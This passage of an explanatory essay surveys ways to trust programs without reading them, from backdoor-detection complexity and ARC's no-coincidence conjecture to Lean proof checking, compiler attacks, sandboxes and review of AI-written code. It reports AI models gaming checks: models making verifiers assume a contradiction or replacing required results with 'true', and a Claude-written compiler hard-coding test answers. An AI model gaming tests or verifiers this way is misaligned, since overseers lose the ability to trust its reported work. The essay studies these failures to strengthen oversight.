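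Canetti and colleagues propose an approach that needs less computation and is based on reversible circuits. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates, so it always finishes, and it is reversible if each output comes from exactly one input. Their obfuscator would make a long series of small random changes that preserve the circuit's behaviour. Its security depends on new assumptions, one of which may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false. They point out that there is no feasible way to know for sure whether a given circuit simply returns every input unchanged. This is decidable, since a tool could try every input, but a circuit with 60 input bits has more than 10^18 possible inputs.

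### Short proofs that something is absent

If a circuit has a backdoor password, the password is a short proof of the backdoor, since anyone can check it by entering it. ("Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.) The question "Does this circuit have a backdoor?" therefore belongs to NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The opposite question, "Is this circuit free of backdoors?", belongs to a class called coNP. If NP and coNP were the same, every clean circuit would have a short proof that it was clean. Most specialists expect that the classes differ and that some clean circuits therefore have no such proof.

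The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has proposed a weaker claim that might still be true. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a fast verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

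- For every circuit with property P, some short piece of advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all possible inputs. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2^(-n) of producing an output that also does. The probability that none of them does is

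(1 − 2^(-n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n).

For n = 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs each have about a one-in-a-million chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is roughly a million. The probability of no hits is about 1 in 10^455,000. The Center suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, which gives fewer than 10^70,000 possible circuits for n = 20. We should not expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

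Some circuits have property P for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in 20 zeros into an output ending in 20 ones. "It flips every bit" is a short explanation of why that circuit has the property, and the conjecture is that every circuit with property P has a short explanation.

### From 99% to 100%

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without property P, and not just 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because asking whether a backdoor exists can be turned into asking whether a circuit has P. Given a circuit that outputs 1 for a backdoor password and 0 otherwise, one can build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits. It reads a password from the first block and flips every bit of the third unless the password works. If the third block starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if the password works.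 So the new circuit has property P exactly when there is no backdoor.

The 99% version is much easier to satisfy, because the verifier only has to detect structure that could lead to P. Suppose a circuit with n = 20 leaves its first 20 bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 40. By the same kind of estimate, about 37% of such circuits have property P by chance. The verifier has to accept all of those, and if the unchanged bits are the only structure it can detect, it will accept the other 63% too.

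An auditor therefore could not use acceptance as proof that a circuit has no backdoor. The Alignment Research Center wants such explanations for other purposes, such as estimating how likely a neural network is to do something catastrophic.

People might not understand the explanations either. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which describes its later research, an explanation may be as large as the network it describes and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would read it instead of a person.

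### Whether anyone has settled the conjecture

The conjecture dates from 2023, according to a note at the start of the forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, and it appears to be open. It would be true if NP and coNP were equal, so disproving it would also prove that the two classes differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP. (Here P is the class of questions that computers can answer quickly, not the property of circuits.) Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, still describe P versus NP as unresolved on November 28, 2026, so nobody had published a disproof of the conjecture by then.

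That could change soon, after a year in which AI has proved many famous conjectures. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in November that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would not settle the no-coincidence conjecture, whose supporters already expect that NP and coNP differ. The Center thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

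The evidence for the conjecture is thin. In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its supporters report that in their experiments, small circuits with the property always had very obvious structure. They also proved a similar principle for counting triangles in networks of points and lines, but considered that setting too simple to be interesting. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reply was that the principle concerns only facts too surprising to expect anywhere by chance, and that a program happening to stop after exactly 100 steps is not such a fact.

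### Explanations that exist but are hard to find

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists. Suppose someone applies a secure obfuscator to the circuit that flips every bit. The original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices could serve as a short explanation of the result, since a verifier could repeat the obfuscation and compare. But someone who has only the obfuscated circuit might have no practical way to recover either.

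The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that, in the worst case, this kind of obfuscation would defeat its analysis of a finished neural network. ARC plans to record structure while training creates it, but does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

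## Certifying a program without reading it

A program's author may find it easy to give an explanation that would be hard to recover from the finished program. A person or an AI system writing a program can also write a proof that it works, and a short program can check the proof. The auditor has to trust the checker and read the claim being proved, but doesn't have to read the program.

### A proof about the adder

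The brainfuck adder does its work in the loop `[<+>-]`. Suppose the loop starts with a in the first cell, b in the second and the pointer on the second. The claim is that it stops with the remainder of a + b after division by 256 in the first cell. Call the contents of the two cells at any later moment x and y. The proof consists of two notes attached to the loop:

- **Invariant:** before and after every pass, x + y has the same remainder as a + b after division by 256, and the pointer is on the second cell.
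- **Countdown:** every pass lowers y by exactly one.

A checker then has three steps to carry out:

1. Confirm that the invariant holds at the start. It does, because x = a and y = b.
2. Confirm that one pass preserves it. The commands `<+>-` add one to x, subtract one from y and return the pointer to the second cell, so the sum stays the same. If x was 255, it wraps round to 0 and the sum drops by 256, which leaves the remainder unchanged. A pass begins only if y is not zero, so y never wraps.
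3. Confirm that the claim follows. The loop must stop, because y is at most 255 and falls by one each time. At that point y is 0, so x is the remainder of a + b.

These steps require only the table of eight commands and some arithmetic, so nobody has to recognise the loop as an adder. If someone changes it to `[<++>-]`, each pass raises the sum by one, and the second step fails.

In a longer program, each loop has its own notes, and the proof's conclusion about one piece becomes the starting assumption for the next. A thousand clerks could each check one loop without seeing the whole program or knowing its purpose. The auditor would read only the final claim, which for the adder is that it outputs the sum of its two input bytes, up to wrap-around. Someone who wanted to add typed digits could tell from this claim that the adder was the wrong program.

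Finding the notes is the hard part, and Rice's theorem implies that no tool can always do it. The checker doesn't have to find them because the author supplies them.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula described a general scheme of this kind, called proof-carrying code, for computers that receive programs from strangers:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory.
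2. The sender supplies a program in machine code, together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. A tool on the receiver's computer goes through the program and works out which logical statement has to be true for the program to obey the policy.
4. A checker confirms that the proof establishes that statement, and the receiver runs the program.

Necula and Peter Lee had already tried this on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs to decide which network messages to pass on. Their policy let a filter read the message and write to a small scratch area, but banned backward jumps, so every filter would finish. The receiver did not need to trust the sender or the network. If someone altered a filter on the way, the proof would normally no longer be valid for it, and if it was still valid, the altered filter obeyed the policy too.

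Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) describes the ideal kernel as a few thousand lines long, short enough for people to audit completely. The AI that writes the proofs can be arbitrarily complicated, because the kernel checks its work.

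The proofs can also be unreadable because, in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement is right, as ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of Lean and was produced in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. Probably nobody will ever read the whole Fermat proof, but mathematicians can still rely on it if the checker is sound and the final statement is Fermat's.

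### What mathematicians still have to read

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains what a reader has to check before relying on such code. The first thing to check is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

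Xena's example misstates Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Nobody could prove that version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat knew, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

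Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not presented the code in these cases as a proof of the main theorem. In December, OpenAI followed with a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Lean had checked one counterexample, which is all a disproof needs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the accompanying papers go further and conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

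A short statement can depend on many definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's statement means in Lean, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong entry in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

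*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof. Lean can therefore accept a formal proof while the prose version contains a mistake. Mathematicians care about this because they want to understand why a theorem is true. A software auditor can usually ignore the prose, as long as the formal theorem is about the program that will run.

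### Mistakes in the checker

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is a famous open question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because its kernel did not check one part of certain data definitions. This bug made it possible to prove any statement. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

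Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a second checker written independently in another language. Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, objected to relying on such checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

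But nanoda's failure had a different cause, which its developer had fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, and Kumar had used an older version. De Moura also reports that an AI system from OpenAI then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. That is the kind of case Paulson had not seen, although it came from a deliberate search for bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) list three soundness problems, found with AI, that the September version fixed.

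Lean's developers have since applied the method to the checker itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that standard set theory (with some extensions) is free of contradictions. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the two checkers aren't completely independent.

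According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but an auditor who relies on a checker has to assume that somebody will try. Because the same few thousand lines of code check every proof, each bug fix improves the checks on all programs.

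### How often AI can prove its programs correct

In vericoding, a language model takes a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in three languages. Dafny and Verus, which is for Rust programs, search for much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the model must supply more of it. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages between attempts.

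| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The last column shows the models' combined results, so the third column is a better guide to what someone using one model could expect. Most of the tasks took fewer than 100 lines of code. On an older test, where models were given the program and only had to supply the proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025.

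*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on C functions, using the VeriFast verifier. Of 2,727 attempts, 31.4% passed. The rate was 51.2% for the simpler functions but only about 12% for functions with loops and for concurrent ones, in which several processes run at once. For a loop, the model has to find an invariant, as the adder also requires.

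These rates understate what the latest systems can do, since an AI has now formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Proofs about everyday code also take little effort now. ImperialViolet built a decompressor in Lean and wanted a proof that its decoding table always had the right size and that each symbol in use led to every state in exactly one way. Several language models could prove this in about 20 minutes, though they had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier. By comparison, people verified the seL4 operating-system kernel by hand, and its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*.

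A model can also pass the verifier by cheating. It may insert a command that makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, or replace the required result with "true". Bursuc and colleagues rejected the first kind of answer and prevented models from changing the specification. They then inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original task. The models had met these specifications without cheating, but the specifications did not capture what the researchers intended.

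Later projects try to detect such problems automatically. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) mentions AxDafny, a system that looks for missing or trivially true requirements and for commands that bypass the proof. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), where the model also writes the specification, an answer counts as a success only if the specification covers all the requirements and the verifier accepts the program.

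### Testing a program that has a proof

zlib is a compression library that countless programs use. In early 2026 Claude translated it into Lean, with little human guidance, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for files under one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another Claude agent attacked the result, called lean-zip, with fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs. The agent had no access to the proofs and didn't know that there were any.

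After about 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean code of lean-zip. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives had no proofs. A file of 156 bytes could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program crashed while trying to reserve the memory.
- Lean's runtime, the ready-made code that every Lean program relies on, calculated how much memory to reserve by adding 24 to the requested size. For an enormous request, the sum wrapped round like a brainfuck cell, and the runtime reserved about 23 bytes for far more data than that.

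The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct, but the tests used the actual runtime and could reveal faults in it. This is a good reason to test even a program that has a proof.

Tests are much weaker evidence that a program never does something. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A million random tests without a failure therefore make it unlikely that the program fails on more than about 3 inputs in a million. It would take roughly 626 billion random attempts to have a 95% chance of hitting a backdoor password of eight lower-case letters. Fuzzers do better by keeping inputs that make new parts of the program run, which can help them guess a password one letter at a time. That does not work if the program compares only the password's SHA-256 fingerprint.

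An AI system that can see the tests may also write a program that does little more than pass them. De Moura gives the example of a C compiler written by Claude that contained fixed answers for its test suite. Bursuc and colleagues hid their tests from the models to prevent this. A proof covers every input, so a model can't produce one by memorising examples, though it can still exploit a weak specification.

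### From source code to executable

A proof or a review usually concerns source code, but the computer runs the executable that a compiler made from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture how an attacker could use this gap. He described a compiler with two additions:

1. When it compiles the login program, it inserts a backdoor.
2. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.

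The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes the additions from its source. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler finds nothing wrong. But compiling the clean compiler source with the existing executable produces another corrupted compiler, which does the same when it compiles that source.

David Wheeler developed a test for this attack in the 2000s, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that compiler A is under suspicion, and that its executable is supposed to be the result of A compiling its own source. The auditor needs a second compiler, B, from somewhere else:

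1. Compile A's source with B. The result should behave like A, although its machine code will look different, because B translates in its own way.
2. Use that result to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect executable, byte by byte.

If A has not been tampered with, both files come from the same source and from compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly. If A contains Thompson's additions, the files will differ, unless B contains the same attack. Nobody has to read any machine code. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. The source may still contain a backdoor, though a reader could find it.

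The comparison works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same file, and many programs fail this because the compiler records the time or a folder name. Developers call a build reproducible when they have removed such differences. Several people can then compile the program independently and compare the results, so an attacker would have to corrupt all their computers in the same way to go unnoticed. An auditor who reruns a Python generator and compares its output with the submitted brainfuck makes the same check.

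The compiler may also contain ordinary mistakes, which every reproducible copy would share. Translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks for these one translation at a time. Suppose a compiler replaces the brainfuck loop `[->+++<]` with y = y + 3x and x = 0. A separate tool proves that the two versions always have the same effect. If the compiler replaced `[--]` with x = 0, the proof would fail, because the loop never ends when x is odd. Since the tool checks only the compiler's output, it doesn't matter how complicated or badly written the compiler is.

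This gap has caused trouble in Lean too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that cuts a piece out of a text. By its definition, the function should have returned an empty text when asked for one byte at an impossibly distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof rely on running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text was equal to a non-empty one, and then derive Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. The bogus proof listed an extra assumption, that the compiler is correct, which would have warned anyone who looked.

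Con-leche's developers use a safeguard similar to Wheeler's test. They had an AI translate the checker from Lean into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. The two versions pass through different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug. Proofs about machine code itself remain difficult. ImperialViolet tried to have language models write fast machine-level code and prove it equivalent to Lean functions, but this worked only for tiny functions.

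### What a sandbox can and cannot prevent

A sandbox limits what a program is allowed to do without anyone having to understand the code or prove anything about it. Xena's author compiled Anthropic's 13 million lines of AI-generated code in a sandbox because such code could in theory delete every file on the computer.

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) takes this idea further with a programming language in which programs can only propose actions. Each proposal is a short record that contains, for example, "refund", a customer's name and an amount. A separate system compares the proposal with a list of rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. The system can check whether a 40-euro refund is above the limit by comparing two numbers, whereas it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever pay out too much.

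McCann, who works for a company that develops such a system, has machine-checked proofs that no action in this model can bypass the rules. The evidence that the actual software matches the model comes from tests with about 70,000 random inputs, which found no disagreement. The sandbox is itself a program that may have bugs, as the FORCEDENTRY attack on iPhones showed. But it is usually smaller than the programs it contains, and one sandbox can serve many of them.

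Sandboxes are much less effective against harm that a program can do through its permitted outputs. A refund program that stays below the limit every time can still pay the wrong people. Linus Åkesson's rigged detector for nuclear inspections needed permission only to answer "yes" or "no", so even the strictest sandbox would have let through the false "yes" that did the harm.

This limitation also applies to AI systems that write code. A sandbox can keep a coding agent away from the network and other people's files, but the agent is still allowed to output a program, which someone will later run elsewhere with more permissions. That program needs its own sandbox or proof.

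### Who checks the specification

The main objection to all of this is that somebody still has to read the specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. For example, the theorem about lean-zip guarantees that decompression reverses compression, but a pair of programs that copied the file without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that other programs can open the files either, so lean-zip's developers relied on the original library's tests for that.

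A specification can also leave out a property that nobody thought of. De Moura describes a cryptographic library that gives the right answers but takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker could work out the key by timing it. A proof that the answers are right would not reveal this. De Moura proposes adding a requirement that running time not depend on the key, which would make it impossible to prove the faulty version correct, but somebody has to know about the danger before they can add the requirement.

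Kleppmann accepts that the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly, but considers this progress because writing a specification is far easier than writing a proof by hand. AI could also translate specifications into ordinary language for people who cannot read the formal version. Kleppmann expects the translation to lose some subtleties but thinks the risk is manageable.

Bastounis and colleagues are more pessimistic about translation. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the other impossibility results, this applies to a method that has to work for every text. Someone who wants a program to add two numbers can usually settle an ambiguity by saying, for example, what should happen when the sum is above 255, though the more common risk is probably that nobody asks them.

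De Moura suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification of a complicated one. This suits Turing tarpits particularly well. Claude Opus 4.6 needed 24,500 bytes of brainfuck to read two typed numbers and print their sum, which takes one line in Python. Given a proof that the two programs always produce the same output, an auditor could read only the Python. For a large program like Doom, the specification might be as long as the original C code, since nothing much shorter would describe everything the game should do. The auditor would still have something a programmer can read instead of hundreds of megabytes of brainfuck.

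Some specifications also have to be written only once. The policy for packet filters was the same for every filter, and "never writes outside its own memory" makes sense for almost any program. Such general rules exclude many attacks but don't establish that a program does its job. Whether a voting program counts correctly depends on the rules of the election, and people may disagree about those. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device contains value judgments, but argues that making it formal and public at least lets people see those judgments and object to them.

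It also matters who writes the specification. De Moura argues that it should define correctness independently of the AI that wrote the code. Åkesson hid the flaw in the detector by giving the familiar name `float_t` an unfamiliar definition, and a dishonest author could do the same in a specification. If inspectors wrote their own requirement that every count in the spectrum affect the comparison, no one could prove that Åkesson's program meets it, because the program ignores half the counts.

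## What this implies for reviewing AI-generated code

Most programs have neither a proof of correctness nor a specification exact enough to allow one. The usual check on AI-written code is still a review, in which a person or another AI system examines a proposed change before it goes into use. The code is normally in a language such as Python or Java, so reviewers rarely struggle with the notation. Their main difficulties are the amount of code and flaws that are easy to miss even in clear code.

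### How AI-written code differs from code by people

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions that people had published on GitHub, each with a short description of its purpose. Three AI models wrote their own versions from the descriptions. Automatic tools then measured every version and searched it for known patterns of insecure code:

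| | People | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: average lines | 12.7 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Python: independent paths (a measure of branching) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Python: functions with a security flaw | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: average lines | 13.4 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Java: independent paths | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Java: functions with a security flaw | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

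The AI versions were shorter, had fewer branches and drew on a smaller vocabulary. In length, they were the opposite of Claude Opus 4.6's brainfuck program for adding two typed numbers, which took 24,500 bytes. But the AI versions also contained more security flaws. One of the most serious kinds, called command injection, turned up 13,419 times in ChatGPT's Python and 2,243 times in the human versions. It can fit on one line:

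```python
os.system("ping " + host)
```

This line checks whether another computer responds. If a user enters `example.com; rm notes.txt` as the host, the computer running the code contacts example.com and then deletes `notes.txt`, because the semicolon separates two commands. Anyone who knows Python can follow the line, but to see the danger a reviewer has to ask who controls the value of `host`.

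The most common complaint about Qwen's Python, with 213,264 cases, was that a function accepted a value and never used it. This is often harmless, but it matters when the value is a setting like `dry_run`, which programmers often use to make a program list what it would do without doing it. If a function `delete_old_files(folder, dry_run)` ignored the setting, it would delete the files anyway, while a reviewer who read only the first line would expect the setting to prevent that.

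The comparison is somewhat unfair to both sides. The human functions came from complete projects, while the models received little more than a description, so some of the AI code may be short because it leaves out unusual cases. The tools never ran the code, so their results don't show whether it worked. People also did worse in one category, with 13,157 missing checks for unusual conditions in their Python against 1,539 in ChatGPT's.

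The models are also old. ChatGPT's answers came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested four more recent Claude models on 26 Python tasks from a collection built around common security weaknesses. Two scanning tools found no problems in 31% of the weakest model's first drafts and 54% of those by Opus 4.8, the strongest. Because these tasks are especially prone to security mistakes, the figures don't measure how often the models write insecure code in ordinary work, but they show that newer models still have the problem.

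### More code than people can read

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the extra lines still add to a reviewer's work, because useless lines take as long to read as useful ones.

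Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. AI now writes code faster than a senior engineer can read it. Citing research on code review, Depierre (2026) says in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* that reviewers miss many more defects when they go faster than about 400 lines an hour, and that they tire after about an hour. If an engineer who added 200 lines a day in 2024 now adds 1,600, somebody would have to spend four hours a day reviewing them at 400 lines an hour. Depierre guesses that the average person can manage about two one-hour sessions a day.

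Many engineers report such a backlog. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that the number of pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in this answer.

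Larger data sets leave room for another explanation. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff takes the results as evidence that firms produce code faster than developers can read it. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about an earlier version of their paper, draws a different conclusion. Firms with coding agents wrote about 30% more lines but did not complete significantly more tasks. Pull requests stayed the same size, yet reviewers asked for almost twice as many changes to each.

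That pattern suggests that poor drafts are part of the problem. If so, hiring more reviewers would not address the underlying cause. The two explanations are compatible, because a draft sent back twice has to be read three times. Some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would increase the number of requested changes regardless of code quality.

People still review AI-generated code in open-source projects, where both code and reviews are public. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that in mid-2025 more than half of the accepted pull requests by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people.

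However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had run the agent. The corresponding figure for pull requests by people was 21.5%. The agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such data can't show whether oversight is getting stronger or weaker. The records also don't show how carefully anyone read the code before approving it.

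### What people notice in AI-written code

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task instructions did not mention security. One task was to build the part of a web service that lets users edit their profiles.

None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request to the AI, although they had just discussed it. Only two caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the profile program accepted any user number sent with a request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other fixed a bug and then asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The AI's reply mentioned attacks that flood a service with requests, which the engineer had not considered. The other 12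 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems.

Fourteen people are too few to show how often engineers miss such flaws. Even in a random sample, two successes out of 14 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%, and the researchers found these participants through professional networks and referrals. The participants also chose their own tasks, and one said the same result would not be good enough at work. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the lapses. Reviewers often forget about security in human-written code too, as the experiments on input validation showed.

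The study shows that people can explain a danger and then fail to look for it a few minutes later. It found no sign that experience helped, but with only two successes, a real effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The engineers had a harder job in one respect than the reviewers of the voting program Pvote, who knew which 100 lines contained a bug.

In an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, which Bappy and colleagues cite, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a comparison group without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. If that still holds with newer assistants, a developer's confidence is poor evidence that a change is safe.

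### AI as a reviewer

AI can also review the code. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on old changes and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. The company's engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a substantial gain.

*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the reviewer was introduced. Neither figure measures what the reviewer misses. A reviewer that commented only on the most obvious mistakes would also have few findings marked as wrong.

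Reviews also do more than catch bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments were about defects. Most of the others suggested better approaches, passed on knowledge or enforced the team's conventions. If AI takes over the reading, the team may catch as many bugs as before but have fewer people who know how the program works when something breaks.

Automated review is more useful when the AI also repairs what it finds, but the repairs need checking too. In Surikov's experiment, one model reviewed the code and another rewrote it. Scanning tools then found 42% fewer problems on average, and 57% fewer when the second model also received the tools' reports on its first draft. The same tools graded the result, so part of the extra gain may come from code that satisfies those tools in particular. Depending on the model and set-up, 15% to 22% of the repairs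 introduced a type of problem that the first draft did not have.

In Kerner's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. How much a review helps depends on whether the reviewer misses the same flaws as the code's author. Suppose the author's own check misses 30% of flaws and a second reviewer also misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of flaws get past both, but if they miss exactly the same flaws, the second review catches nothing new and 30% still get through.

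A model reviewing its own work probably falls between these extremes. Gemini had helped write the code, and it still gave a useful answer when the engineer asked about remaining concerns. Some flaws evidently get through because nobody asks about them, and a standing instruction to check every change for security would be an easy remedy.

### Does a person have to read every line?

The cautious approach is to review all AI-generated code, because the developer who submits a change is responsible for all of it. Osmani gave this advice about two years ago but no longer does.

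Depierre argues that requiring human review defeats the purpose of using AI. If a professional has to review everything properly, the reviewer's speed limits the whole process to a few thousand lines a day at best, and more realistically fewer than 1,000, including tests, settings and other routine material. If people skip the review, they lose the safeguard that was supposed to make AI's mistakes acceptable.

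AI assistants made more mistakes when Depierre wrote this, nearly a year before publishing it in July 2026, but the limits on human reading have not changed since. The argument assumes that a person is the only competent checker and that every line needs the same attention. For some programs, a proof checker or a sandbox makes the first assumption false. The second is false when a mistake would do little harm, as in a script that draws a chart for one colleague. Depierre's argument is convincing for code that could do serious damage and that only a human reader can check.

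In the September essay, Osmani proposes a middle course. Every change gets some review, often by AI, and a person owns the decision to release it and chooses how closely to read it. How much close reading a team can skip depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani, who helps build a tool that writes code, acknowledges not being neutral.

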